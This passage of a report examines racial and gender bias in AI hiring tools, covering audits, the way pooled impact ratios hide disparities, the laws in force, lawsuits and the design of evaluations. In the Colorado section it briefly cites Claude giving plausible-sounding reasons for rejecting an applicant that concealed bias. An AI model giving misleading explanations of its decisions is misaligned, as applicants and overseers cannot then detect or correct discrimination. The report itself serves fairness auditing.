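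The design probably exaggerates how closely recruiters would follow such advice. The four suitable candidates were equally good, and participants had to choose two from one group and one from the other. Someone with no preference could reasonably let the AI break the tie. The participants were also recruited online, and their choices had no real consequences. Earlier findings are mixed on whether people reduce a model's bias or add to it. But recruiters often have to choose between good candidates who are closely matched, and a recruiter who mostly follows the software in those cases would pass on its bias.

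Wilson and colleagues didn't tell anyone that the AI had passed an audit or that its text was free of bias, so their experiment can't show whether being told this makes people follow the AI more.

### When rewriting is still worth doing

A defender of rewriting could argue that it costs almost nothing and may do some good whatever its effect on applications. An employer can decide without an experiment that "hunter mentality" is a silly phrase for a job advertisement. Kaiser and colleagues themselves acknowledge that diversity programmes can increase trust among the groups they are meant to help.

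A small change in wording can also lead to larger changes at a company. When Lever had about ten employees, they argued over whether its recruiting software should include a field for "culture fit". The company left the field out by default, and the argument prompted an engineer, Rachael Stedman, to give a presentation on diversity and inclusion. Nahm calls that presentation a turning point. Lever later changed how it interviewed, rejected and paid people. But this is an investor's account of a success, and companies where a similar discussion led nowhere are less likely to be written about.

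The reply holds when the employer then changes how it chooses people and someone is responsible for the results. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Alexandra Kalev and others, who found that hiring and promotion goals for which employers were accountable increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

Debiasing the text fails when the rewrite replaces those changes, or when the employer uses it to answer a complaint. In *Diversity programs give illusion of corporate fairness, study shows* (2013), Cheryl Kaiser advises companies to examine their own data instead of assuming that a programme works because it exists. Publishing the data would help outsiders too. In her team's first experiment, the promotion figures changed people's opinion of the company more than four times as much as the diversity statement did.

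## What do bias audits and the law check, and what have they missed?

Most bias audits check whether a tool selects different groups at similar rates, and the result can depend on which jobs the auditor pools. The screening company pymetrics passed an outside audit in 2020, and its own analysis of real applicants found no adverse impact. Researchers who later examined each job separately found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the jobs they could test. New York City's audit law seems to permit the pooled calculation that hid this adverse impact, and few other rules require an independent test.

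### Games instead of résumés

Pymetrics builds models that assess applicants from games instead of text, so a name, hobby or college can't reveal an applicant's background to them. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role also play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to tell them apart from other players in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers are likely to reject everyone else without a person looking at their applications.

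Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences before it released a model. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes how the company tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, with each group in equal proportion. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the smallest gaps between groups. If no version passed the four-fifths rule, it released none. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it also checked models frequently once they were assessing real applicants, and compared an AI audit to the safety test of a new car.

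### The audit that pymetrics passed

Four computer scientists from Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

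The auditors read the company's code and the records of seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They also tried to produce a biased model by manipulating the data about an employer's current staff, but the process either corrected the bias or stopped. The software did not prevent the company's data scientists from skipping the fairness test, but each had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed.

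The auditors concluded that the company had passed, subject to stated limitations that now look more important than the pass. The audit covered only the steps before a model went into use. The auditors could not verify that the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job, and they warned that the fairness tests might be flawed if it did not. Their main reassurance was that the company retested its models each year on real applicants, but they did not audit that retesting. By agreement, they also left out combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

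So the audit established that the company's fairness test before release worked as described, but not that the models treated real applicants fairly, although readers could easily take it that way. *Can AI be Accountable?* (October 2025) still presented the audit as an example of accountable AI done well. The economist Sarah Bana, who worked on the later study, had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. In an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), she told Smith that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

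### One job at a time

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's recommendations from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Across all the applications pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.525 ÷ 0.583, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

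But employers fill one position at a time, and the federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
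|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

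An example with two positions shows how pooling can hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the authors' own summary of the study, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the problem, but the numbers here are invented.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 for White applicants |
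| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 for Black applicants |

The pooled ratio is 0.90, the same as in the real data. Yet a Black applicant for the finance job has only 60% of a White applicant's chance, and better odds at the warehouse don't help someone who wants to work in finance.

Pooling can even reverse the result when groups apply for different jobs. Suppose 70% of 300 Black applicants and 90% of 100 White applicants are recommended for one position, while 10% of 100 Black applicants and 20% of 300 White applicants are recommended for a more selective one. The ratios for Black applicants are 0.78 and 0.50, so both positions fall short. But the pooled rates are 55% for Black applicants and 37.5% for White applicants, because most Black applicants applied for the less selective job. An auditor who saw only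 the pooled rates would conclude that White applicants were at a disadvantage.

In the interview with Smith, Bana said that the real data roughly followed the pattern of the warehouse example, with gaps in opposite directions cancelling out. The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps in that direction were rare. Most positions had modest gaps or none, which diluted the large gaps when all positions were combined.

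Averages within an occupation hid adverse impact almost as well. The average ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales, 0.83 in business and finance, and 0.81 in computing and mathematics, all above the 0.8 threshold. But 16.7% of the computing and mathematics positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was based on eight positions.

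The company's earlier figures hinted at this. Its researchers had reported an average ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates across the models they could test, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about a tenth of the models would have been below 0.8. Some of that spread was probably chance, but a reader who saw only the average would not have known to check for models below 0.8.

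### How much weight the figures can bear

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Before correction for testing so many positions, 136 showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The correction aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positive results. It reduced the count to 82, of which perhaps four are false alarms. Comparing each group with whichever group did best at that position does exaggerate gaps slightly, because the best result is partly luck.

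Position size affects the 25.87% figure. A gap is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with many applicants, so the positions that fail the test tend to be large ones, which account for a large share of applications. News coverage has also misreported the figure, which is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position that failed the test was 30.70%.

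Race data were missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether the company could ask, and applicants could decline to answer. The company had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess anyone's race, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. For Black applicants, that left out more than half of the 1,746 positions. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. They are probably right about the number of positions and people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

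The study also can't show that any employer broke the law. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city. Even for jobs under US law, an employer might be able to justify the procedure, and the researchers had no data on how well the recommended applicants later performed. Without such data, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) overstates the findings when it describes the roughly 40,000 additional applications as coming from "qualified" candidates. Stanford HAI also overstates them when it says such tools "increase racial bias", because the study did not compare the models with how the same employers would have chosen without them.

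Nobody has established the cause. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, which would be a form of leakage. In one game, players pop balloons to show their tolerance for risk, and she points out that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. A mismatch between the bias group and the real applicants, which the 2020 auditors had warned about, would explain how models that passed before release later failed. These explanations could all be true.

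Outsiders could make this discovery only because the company shared its data voluntarily. Under the agreement, the company could review drafts for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it could not edit or block the findings. It could also start fixing any problem the researchers found and have them mention this in the publication. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on December 31, 2025. No other team can recheck the results without a new agreement, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to sign one.

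Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Rejection by every employer

An audit of one tool at one employer also misses what happens when a person applies to several employers that use the same vendor. The vendor stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one employer, so an applicant could receive the same score twice and believe that two companies had considered them separately.

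The employers usually use different models, but the models' decisions still tend to agree. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418 to the fourth power). In the data, 10% were, and 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten. A more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, also predicts fewer people rejected everywhere than were observed.

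To see whether these people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers asked the company to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Every applicant with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought. Under that limit, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

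Some of this agreement would occur without a shared vendor, because separate employers would also agree about a weak applicant. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, whose decisions looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the experimenters deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was weak.

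Discrimination law gives these applicants little protection unless the pattern of rejections correlates with a protected trait. If every model rejected the same 5% of applicants in each racial group, all the racial impact ratios would be 1.

### What the rules require

The table shows the status of the main rules in December 2026. "Results" means the rule applies to who gets selected, and "documents" means it mainly requires records, notices or descriptions of a process.

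| Rule | Status | Test before use | Independent tester | Results or documents | Covers a tool that only rewrites advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law (Title VII) | In force | Not required | Not required | Results, once someone complains | No, but covers the advertisement |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Required | Required | Results, with no pass mark | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties start December 2, 2027 | Required | Not required for most hiring tools | Both, but mostly documents | Probably not |
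| California civil rights rules | In force | Not required, but useful in court | Not required | Results, once someone complains | Probably not |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | Starts January 1, 2027 | Not required | Not required | Documents | Probably not |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | In force | Not required | Not required | Results, once someone complains, and a notice | Possibly |

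Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment but doesn't require employers to test a tool before they use it. It also bans job advertisements that state a preference for one sex or race, with narrow exceptions. An employer must delete "male candidates only" but doesn't have to replace a word like "dominant". In 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still bring these cases themselves if they can find out enough about how a tool treated them.

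### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to requiring an independent test before use. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. However, the employer or vendor normally pays for the audit, as the vendor pymetrics did for an audit in 2020.

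The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. Including combinations improves on the 2020 audit. In the data Bommasani and colleagues analysed, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a much higher share than for Black applicants as a whole.

Local Law 144 doesn't require ratios for age or disability, or any check of whether the tool picks suitable people. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

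For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can be misleading when the shortlist is short. In the earlier example of ten applicants, the median score is 69.5, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women score above it. The published ratio for men would therefore be 0.67, even though a shortlist of two would contain no women.

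The law also appears to allow the pooling that hid the disparities at pymetrics. The city's rules describe a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues think the accompanying calculation merges all the positions. If they are right, the published ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.90, and no employer or applicant would have learned about the 82 positions.

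Compliance seems to be low, though nobody can measure it precisely. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues that Bommasani and colleagues cite, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide themselves whether they meet that description, so one can avoid an audit by concluding that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. In the experiment on AI recommendations described earlier, some people followed the advice even though they rated it as unimportant.

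Enforcement has depended largely on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Few applicants know enough to complain, because an employer that doesn't think the law covers its tool won't tell them about the tool.

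The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about candidates, so it doesn't cover a tool that only rewrites advertisements or redacts résumés. A model that then scores the redacted résumés would be covered if the employer relied on it heavily enough.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats most recruitment software as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", filter applications and evaluate candidates. Developers of such systems will have to:

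- identify and reduce risks, and test the system against measures chosen in advance
- examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and overrule it

Employers that use these systems will have lighter duties than developers. They will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants that they are using it.

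These duties will apply to recruitment systems from December 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues and Lichtenberg both give. Existing EU discrimination law applies in the meantime.

The Act goes further than Local Law 144 by requiring developers to look for bias and reduce it before they sell a system. But developers of recruitment tools normally assess their own compliance. The Act also doesn't specify a measure such as the impact ratio or require developers to publish their results by job. A company with a process like the one at pymetrics could probably document a great deal of testing, but it's hard to predict whether the authorities would then ask about each position.

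A system that decides who sees a job advertisement is clearly on the high-risk list. One that only changes the wording probably isn't high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that improve the result of work a person has already completed. Its preamble gives the example of software that improves the language of a document someone has already drafted. A rewriter that replaces "dominant" with "motivated" fits that example well. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that writes the whole advertisement and decides which qualifications to list.

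### California, Colorado and Illinois

California's civil rights rules on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that the state's existing discrimination law applies when software makes or assists a hiring decision, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require a bias audit, but if someone sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. So an employer that only has a certificate is in a weaker position than one that can show its results. The rules probably don't cover software that only edits job advertisements, because it makes no decision about an applicant.

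From January 1, 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many larger businesses to notify applicants when software replaces human judgement in hiring, and sometimes to let them opt out. In July 2026 PYMNTS reported that legislators were also advancing bills to impose testing and transparency duties on employers and developers.

Colorado has moved away from mandatory assessment. Its 2024 AI law would have required many employers to assess their high-risk systems for discrimination every year. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. An explanation may help an applicant correct a factual error, but it is a poor way to detect bias, as Claude's plausible reasons for rejecting Todd Baker showed.

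An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires employers to disclose that they are using AI. The law covers recruitment as well as hiring, and its definition of AI includes models that generate text, so it is the rule most likely to cover a rewriter. An employer might be liable if a rewritten advertisement drove away applicants from a protected group, and may have to disclose the rewriter even if it caused no harm. The law doesn't require employers to test for discrimination in advance.

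### The lawsuits against Workday

Where no rule requires a test before use, a lawsuit may be the only way to obtain a tool's results. In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, Hale (2026) reported in June an accusation that Workday's software blocked a man from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Derek Mobley makes the same central claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, which he filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, and he claims that the software discriminated on all three grounds.

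Workday argued that it could not be liable because it is not the employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software to reject applicants. If the theory succeeds, any company that sells a screening tool can't leave all the responsibility for its results to its customers.

In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, so the group could be very large. The decision was preliminary and did not address whether the software discriminates.

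Workday denies that it does. To settle the question, the two sides would need much the same data that Bommasani and colleagues had: who applied for each job, what the software recommended and which group each applicant belonged to. Unlike researchers, lawyers can demand such data from an unwilling company. But Mobley sued in 2023 over jobs he had already been turned down for, and even if a court eventually rules in his favour, it will be too late for him to interview for them.

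## What should an independent evaluation test before a tool is used?

An independent evaluation should test whether a tool changes who gets interviews and offers, using the employer's own prompts and vacancies. Tests on a computer should come first because they cost little and can rule out a bad tool within days. Only a randomised trial with real applicants can show that a tool makes hiring fairer, and most employers are too small to run one alone.

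Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose a shorter protocol for matching software. The employer scores each posting's vocabulary, asks the model to rate imaginary candidates from different groups, applies the four-fifths rule and files the results. This could catch some faults before a posting goes out. But it starts with word lists, which have predicted applications poorly, and it involves no real applicants.

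### Choosing the decision and the measure

The evaluator and the employer should first write down the decision the results will inform, such as whether to run all sales advertisements through the rewriter or keep writing them as the employer does now. That question names the alternative, whereas "Is this tool biased?" is too vague to test. Before anyone sees the data, they should also choose the main measure and the result that would make the employer reject the tool, so that nobody can pick whichever measure happened to improve.

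The choice of measure matters because definitions of fairness conflict. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that a system can't optimise equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive accuracy all at once. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified. A screen that passes exactly those people has equal error rates but an impact ratio of 0.8. To raise the ratio to 1, it would have to make mistakes, such as passing ten unqualified women or rejecting ten qualified men. A vendor may have built its tool around a different definition from the employer's, so the evaluator should ask which one the vendor used.

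### Comparing the original with the rewrite

The first test changes only the text. The evaluator runs a sample of the employer's advertisements through the rewriter, then gives the original and rewritten versions to the same matching model with the same candidates. If the model version or the candidates also change, the evaluator can't tell whether the wording caused a difference in the results.

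An evaluation should run the original text twice to measure how much the output varies on its own. Such variation accounted for most of the sharp changes in Nghiem and colleagues' résumé summaries. The evaluation should also run a paraphrase that keeps the flagged terms, to test whether any rewrite would have the same effect. A person should check that the tool's rewrites preserve the facts, since AutoRefine changed employers' names and the terms of an internship.

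To test a tool that edits résumés, the evaluator compares screening decisions on the original and edited versions, separately for each group. An edit that lowers everyone's score by the same amount has removed useful information without narrowing any gap between groups.

### Counterfactual résumés and real prompts

The evaluation should next run a counterfactual résumé test. Each résumé should go through both the editing tool and the screening model, because the editing tool can add cues of its own. The test should use the same prompt the employer will use, including the company description and any cut-off, because anti-bias instructions that worked in simple prompts failed when Karvonen and Marks added those details.

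If an evaluation uses names to signal race, the names have to do so clearly. When readers miss the signal, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large US résumé audit, cites research in which adding a typically Black surname to a typically Black first name raised the rate at which people perceived the name as Black from 75% to 82.5%.

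If the tool compares candidates with each other, the evaluator should show each pair in both orders and allow ties, because a forced choice can make a trivial preference look like severe discrimination. Chen and Xiao ran their comparisons in both orders, with instructions that forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. A sensible rule is to count a candidate as preferred only if they win in both orders. If the employer's live system forbids ties, the evaluator should also test it that way, since real applicants will face that version.

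The résumés should include borderline candidates, for whom a small bias can change the decision. The test also needs many résumés, though far fewer than a comparison of different people would, because each résumé serves as its own control. Suppose changing the name changes 6% of decisions, 4% to women's disadvantage and 2% to their advantage. Detecting that 2-point gap would take about 1,200 pairs, while comparing unrelated men and women at selection rates near 50% would take about 9,800 people in each group. The 1,200 pairs should come from different résumés, since 60 versions of each of 20 résumés would contain much less information.

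### Replaying past applications by position

Invented résumés are tidier than real ones, so the evaluator should also run the employer's past applications through the new system and compare its choices with the original ones. The evaluator should do this separately for each position, because pooling positions hid the adverse impact at pymetrics.

Real records can reveal disparities that overall results do not show. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, whose staff use software called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall, men and women did about equally well. But in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries, the impact ratio for women was 0.786, and for women aged 46–55 Galdón-Clavell reports a ratio of 0.77.

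Those ratios are just below four-fifths, and an audit that splits its data in many ways will find some low ratios by chance. The records also contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so they can't show that the agency treated comparable women worse.

The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio can't reveal this absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. The evaluator should therefore also compare the candidate pool with the local workforce.

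The agency's records had other gaps that an employer could avoid by planning ahead. The candidate's gender was missing from 24% of the records. Nobody recorded which search terms the staff used or whom the search left out, and the agency did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

Even perfect records can't show who would have applied under a different advertisement, because everyone in them responded to the old one.

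### Following applicants to an offer

An employer can answer that question with a randomised trial. To test a rewriter, the employer can randomise which advertisements the tool edits and change nothing else, which is the design that would have tested Lever's tool. The employer then counts how many people in each group apply, reach an interview, receive an offer and accept it. To test a résumé tool, the employer can randomise by vacancy or by individual application.

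The trial should resemble the planned use. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found that neutral wording attracted women only where few neighbouring advertisements used it, so a trial that rewrites a tenth of a site's advertisements may not predict the effect of rewriting them all. To test this, a large job board could vary the share it rewrites by month or region.

Large randomized trials of hiring tools are possible. The economists Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the applicants as candidates for real customer-service jobs. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led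 job interviews* (2025). The trial didn't involve rewritten text, but an evaluator could track the same outcomes and report them by group.

Testing only a tool's scoring can give the wrong answer, because the kind of interview it scores can also affect who stays in the process. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues randomised 3,296 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on an AI tool's scores than on shortlists based on recruiters' scores of the same interviews. But the recorded interviews that the tool scored also drove applicants away. Only 40% of applicants assigned one completed it, whereas 85% of those who faced no interview confirmed that they were still interested. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

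### A model: two linked experiments

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested applicants and evaluators separately and then combined the results. They advertised a real web-developer job in the United States and gave the same five written interview questions to all 726 people who expressed interest. They told some, chosen at random, that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would.

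| | Told a hiring team would assess | Told AI would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the application | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The changes in completion rates were statistically significant, but the change in women's share, which is what an employer would notice, was not (p = 0.11). In a separate survey, women in technology expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more of them finished.

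In the second experiment, 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, each rated two men and two women from 0 to 100. When the workers could see names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names. When the workers saw both the names and the AI tool's scores, men's lead was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

The last result doesn't rule out a gap as large as the original one. After adjustment for applicants' characteristics, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 points in men's favour to 3.0 in women's. The AI scores also lowered the average rating from 73 to 56. This suggests that evaluators followed the scores closely, so a biased tool would probably have influenced them just as much.

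Someone testing a rewriting tool could copy the design by randomising which advertisement applicants see and, separately, which résumés recruiters see. The hidden-name group is also worth copying, because it showed that the study's evaluators were reacting to gender rather than to differences in the applications. The researchers also registered their plan in advance. Their design doesn't measure hiring rates, because a single vacancy produces too few offers to compare.

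### Job relevance and updates

A tool that picks candidates at random can pass a test of equality, so the evaluator must also check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. One simple check is to submit the same résumé twice, or in two file formats. A score that changes with the file format depends on something other than the candidate. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) treats stable scores as a necessary condition for a valid hiring tool.

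Stable scores aren't enough, because a tool can be consistently wrong. A better check is to compare the scores with later outcomes. *Better Together* (2025) used the results of final interviews. Finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. In their 2026 study, Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. But those outcomes depended on other employers' decisions, so a tool that shared those employers' prejudices would also have looked accurate. Job performance is a better measure, but an employer can observe it only for the people it hired.

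For a tool that rewrites hiring text, job relevance mainly means that the new advertisement still describes the job and the edited résumé still includes the evidence a recruiter needs.

The employer should repeat the computer tests after every model update and whenever it changes the prompt, because the old results may not carry over. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a threshold for flagging biased decisions worked poorly on data other than the data used to set it. Results can also drift without an announced change. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result would have depended on the year it was done. The employer needs a new trial only if the computer test results shift or the applicant pool changes a lot.

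### How biased are human recruiters?

A tool with some bias may still be less biased than the people it replaces. The best US evidence on those people's bias comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies and randomly assigned typically Black or White names. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, an impact ratio of about 0.92.

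Few of the companies were close to that average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women did equally well on average. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same economists graded 97 of the companies. The five with the worst grade contacted White applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.82, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps. A screening tool with an impact ratio of 0.92 at every company would make those five fairer and those 11 less fair.

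An employer therefore needs its own baseline, and the control group in a randomised trial provides one. The employer may also be able to use the baseline to find a remedy other than software. Companies whose calls to applicants came from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but a company could try centralising its recruitment without buying anything.

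The experiment measured first contact at large companies, so it doesn't cover small employers or later stages such as interviews. Software may also have affected some of the results, although the gaps varied little between the outside systems that ran the companies' hiring websites.

### How many applicants a test needs

The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power. If there is no real difference, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and if there is a difference of the expected size, the test detects it 80% of the time. For two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about:

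n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.8 | 17,300 |

All three rows have the same impact ratio, but the more selective the job, the more applicants it takes to confirm the gap.

Showing that a tool closes a gap takes more people than finding the gap, because the evaluator has to compare the gap with and without the tool. If a tool raised women's rate from 40% to 50% and left men's at 50%, the trial would need about 780 people in each of four groups (men and women, with and without the tool), or about 3,100 in total, compared with 770 for finding the original gap.

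An evaluation that randomises advertisements instead of people needs more applicants, because applicants to the same job tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the number of applicants needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of applicants per advertisement and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 applicants per advertisement and a correlation of 0.05, the number needed nearly doubles.

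The smallest subgroups in an evaluation are the first to have too few people to analyse. Avery and colleagues had only 94 people in the live-interview group of their 2026 study, so they left that group out of their analysis by sex and race.

### Small employers and pooled tests

An employer that receives applications from 200 men and 200 women a year, and selects about 10% of them, would need 16 years to collect 3,200 of each. Its software would change many times before then. If it tested after one year, and the true selection rates were 8% for women and 10% for men, it would miss the difference about nine times in ten. A finding of no significant bias would therefore be almost no evidence that the rates were equal.

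Sixteen such employers could reach that number in a year by pooling their results. A vendor is well placed to organise this because its customers use the same tool, and a regulator could require it. The evaluator should still calculate the gap within each position before averaging. The employers would also need to use similar prompts, because otherwise the average would not reflect any one employer's system.

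Pooling can also improve the estimate for a single employer. Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, Kline and colleagues could not measure each company's bias precisely. With 500 applications in each group and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 percentage points, more than the average gap itself. They therefore used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each noisy estimate towards the average. In a simple version:

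estimate = average gap + w × (company's measured gap − average gap)

Here w is the share of the variation in measured gaps that reflects real differences between companies. The real gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so w is 1.9² ÷ (1.9² + 2.7²), or about 0.33. A company with a measured gap of 8 points would get an estimate of about 4. The actual method is more complex and also uses each company's industry. It sorted the companies into four grades, with about a 5% chance of putting two randomly chosen companies in the wrong order.

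A regulator could use such estimates to choose which employers to investigate. Sending more test applications to each vacancy would also help. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) showed the benefit of sending eight applications per vacancy instead of the usual four, using an experiment on 802 vacancies in Mexico City.

### Who pays, who holds the data and who may publish

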